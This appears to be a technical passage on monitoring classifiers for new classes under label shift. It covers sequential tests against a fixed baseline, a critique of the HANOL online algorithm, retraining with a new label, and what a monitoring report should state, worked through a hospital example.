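### Repeating the estimate

New classes often start small. Suppose a new disease appears and its share grows by a quarter of a percentage point each week, while doctors label 50 random patients a week. The chance that they have labelled at least one case of the disease is 12% after the first week, 53% after the third and 97% after the seventh, when the share is 1.75%.

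Unlabelled data are more plentiful but noisier. A hospital with 1,000 patients a week might use the detector that flags 5% of known cases and 60% of new ones. Each week's growth adds only 0.14 percentage points to the flagged fraction, which varies by about 0.7 points by chance, so comparing each week with the one before is unlikely to reveal the disease. Comparing each week with the fixed baseline of 5% works better. After ten weeks, the flagged fraction is 6.4%, about two standard deviations above the baseline. Adding up the weekly excesses over the baseline is better still, because small deviations in the same direction accumulate faster than noise. After ten weeks, the total is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

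The baseline must stay fixed for this to work. If the monitor kept replacing it with recent data, the new disease would gradually become part of what counts as normal. Averaging over a longer window has a similar drawback. A nine-week average has a third of the noise of a single week, but it lags by four weeks, which here puts the estimate one percentage point behind.

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces that chance to about 5%.

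*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies how to detect a change quickly without true labels when only the class shares change. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* suggests that hospitals monitor diagnostic software by comparing the frequencies of its diagnoses with their usual levels. An alarm from either method doesn't show whether a known class has grown or a new one has arrived, but it could be a signal to label more cases that week.

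### New classes in online label shift

Online label shift is the problem of updating a classifier as class shares change in a stream of unlabelled data. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, treated it without a new class. Qian, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Handling New Class in Online Label Shift*, added one. Their algorithm, HANOL, repeats these steps as each small batch arrives:

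1. Estimate the relative shares of the known classes by applying BBSE to the batch.
2. Resample the source data, compare it with a sliding window of recent target cases, and use BBE to estimate the known share. (The paper writes θ for this and at one point calls it the new share.)
3. Use these shares in a loss like EULAC's, and update several copies of the model, some in small steps and some in large ones.
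4. Average the copies, giving more weight to those with a lower estimated loss so far.

Larger steps suit streams whose class shares change faster, and the monitor doesn't require an estimate of that rate in advance.

Step 1 is the weak point because BBSE is a closed-set estimator and the batch includes cases from the new class. In the running example, it would give A a relative share of 0.471 instead of 0.625. Qian and colleagues state that the estimate is correct on average, which is true in general only when no new class is present. Batches of ten cases, the size in their benchmark tests, also make the estimate very noisy. With the same classifier, the standard error for A's share would be about 0.23. Many small updates can average out the noise but not the bias.

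The window in step 2 helps only slightly with sample size. If the default length of 20 means 20 batches, the window holds 200 cases. With the scores from the BBE example and 30,000 source cases, a true new share of 0.20 would give an estimate of 0.126 and a 90% lower limit of only 0.016. With a true share of 0.05, the limit would be zero.

Qian and colleagues prove a bound on HANOL's dynamic regret, which is its total extra loss compared with using the best model in every round. For T rounds and a total change V in the class shares, the regret grows at most in proportion to V^(1/3) T^(2/3). The average extra loss per round therefore shrinks over time if the shares change slowly enough. The proof relies on the shares in the loss being correct on average, so the problem in step 1 affects it too.

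In simulated streams from five image datasets, with two classes withheld as new and three patterns of change, HANOL had a lower error than PULSE in 11 of 15 comparisons. Two further tests used phone-sensor records of how people travel (SHL) and satellite images (fMoW).

| Average error | Fixed classifier | PULSE | HANOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | 47.3% | 38.2% | 36.8% |
| fMoW | 73.2% | 66.3% | 63.2% |

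The gains of 11 and 10 points in the paper's introduction match HANOL's lead over a classifier that never adapts. Its lead over PULSE is 1.4 and 3.2 points, about one standard deviation between runs. Qian and colleagues plot the estimated share of the new class on SHL against the true share and describe the estimate as accurate, but they give no figure for the error, so a hospital would have to test the estimate's accuracy itself.

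Later work addresses related problems. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) notes that existing online methods don't update a network's feature extractor, which could matter if the old features don't separate the new class from the known ones. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates changing shares in a stream under ordinary label shift. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) considers new classes in streams where cases arrive one at a time without labels, distributions drift and some known classes are rare.

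### Giving the new class its own label

Once reviewers can describe the new class consistently and have collected enough examples, the monitor can add it to the source data and retrain the classifier. If reviewers find that the new class is two diseases, each should get its own label. A class that appears only briefly may not justify retraining; *Deep Learning Classification of Lake Zooplankton* notes that taxa appear and disappear over time.

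The detector greatly reduces the labelling needed to collect examples of the new class. In the stratified example, finding 200 new cases would take about 330 labels among flagged cases, compared with 2,900 among random ones. But a training set drawn only from flagged cases would leave out the 13% of new cases that the detector misses, and the retrained classifier might miss them too. Adding unflagged new cases and weighting each case by the number of target cases it represents reduces this problem. In the example, an unflagged case would get six times the weight of a flagged one.

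Some of the labelled cases should stay out of training so that the monitor can measure how often the new classifier gives them each label. With 100 randomly chosen examples, each rate has a standard error of at most five percentage points. These rates form the class's column in the confusion matrix, so BBSE can estimate its share as it does for the other classes. After retraining, the monitor also has to remeasure the detector's false-alarm rate and baseline. From then on, "new" refers to any class still not on the list.

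### What a monitoring report should state

An estimated share is hard to interpret without its assumptions and sample sizes, and estimates from different months may not be comparable. The table shows what a report on the stratified example could contain. The estimate from unlabelled data is illustrative.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | New share 0.069 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.081) from labels; 0.060 from (TED)ⁿ on 10,000 source and 10,000 target cases |
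| Assumptions | Labels: reviewers can recognise cases outside the known classes. (TED)ⁿ: known classes look as they did in training, in the same proportions, and some known cases look like no new case |
| Label check | 120 of 200 flagged and 3 of 300 unflagged cases were new; two reviewers; no missing reviews |
| Smallest noticeable share | 0.9% if the detector flags none of the class, 0.15% if it flags all of it |

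The last row gives the share of the data at which the audit would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one new case. If the detector never flags the new class, that share is 0.9%, because 300 unflagged labels give this chance when the class makes up 1% of the unflagged data, which is 90% of the total. If the detector always flags the class, the share is 0.15%, because 200 flagged labels give the same chance when the class makes up 1.5% of the flagged 10%.

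In weeks without labels, the smallest new-class share that a test is likely to detect depends on the detector. With a known 5% false-alarm rate and a 60% detection rate, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a new share of about 3.3% among 1,000 patients, or about 1% among 10,000. If the detector caught only 10% of new cases, the share would have to reach about 36% among 1,000 patients. A report of no new class should therefore give the smallest share the test was likely to detect and the detection rate used to calculate it.
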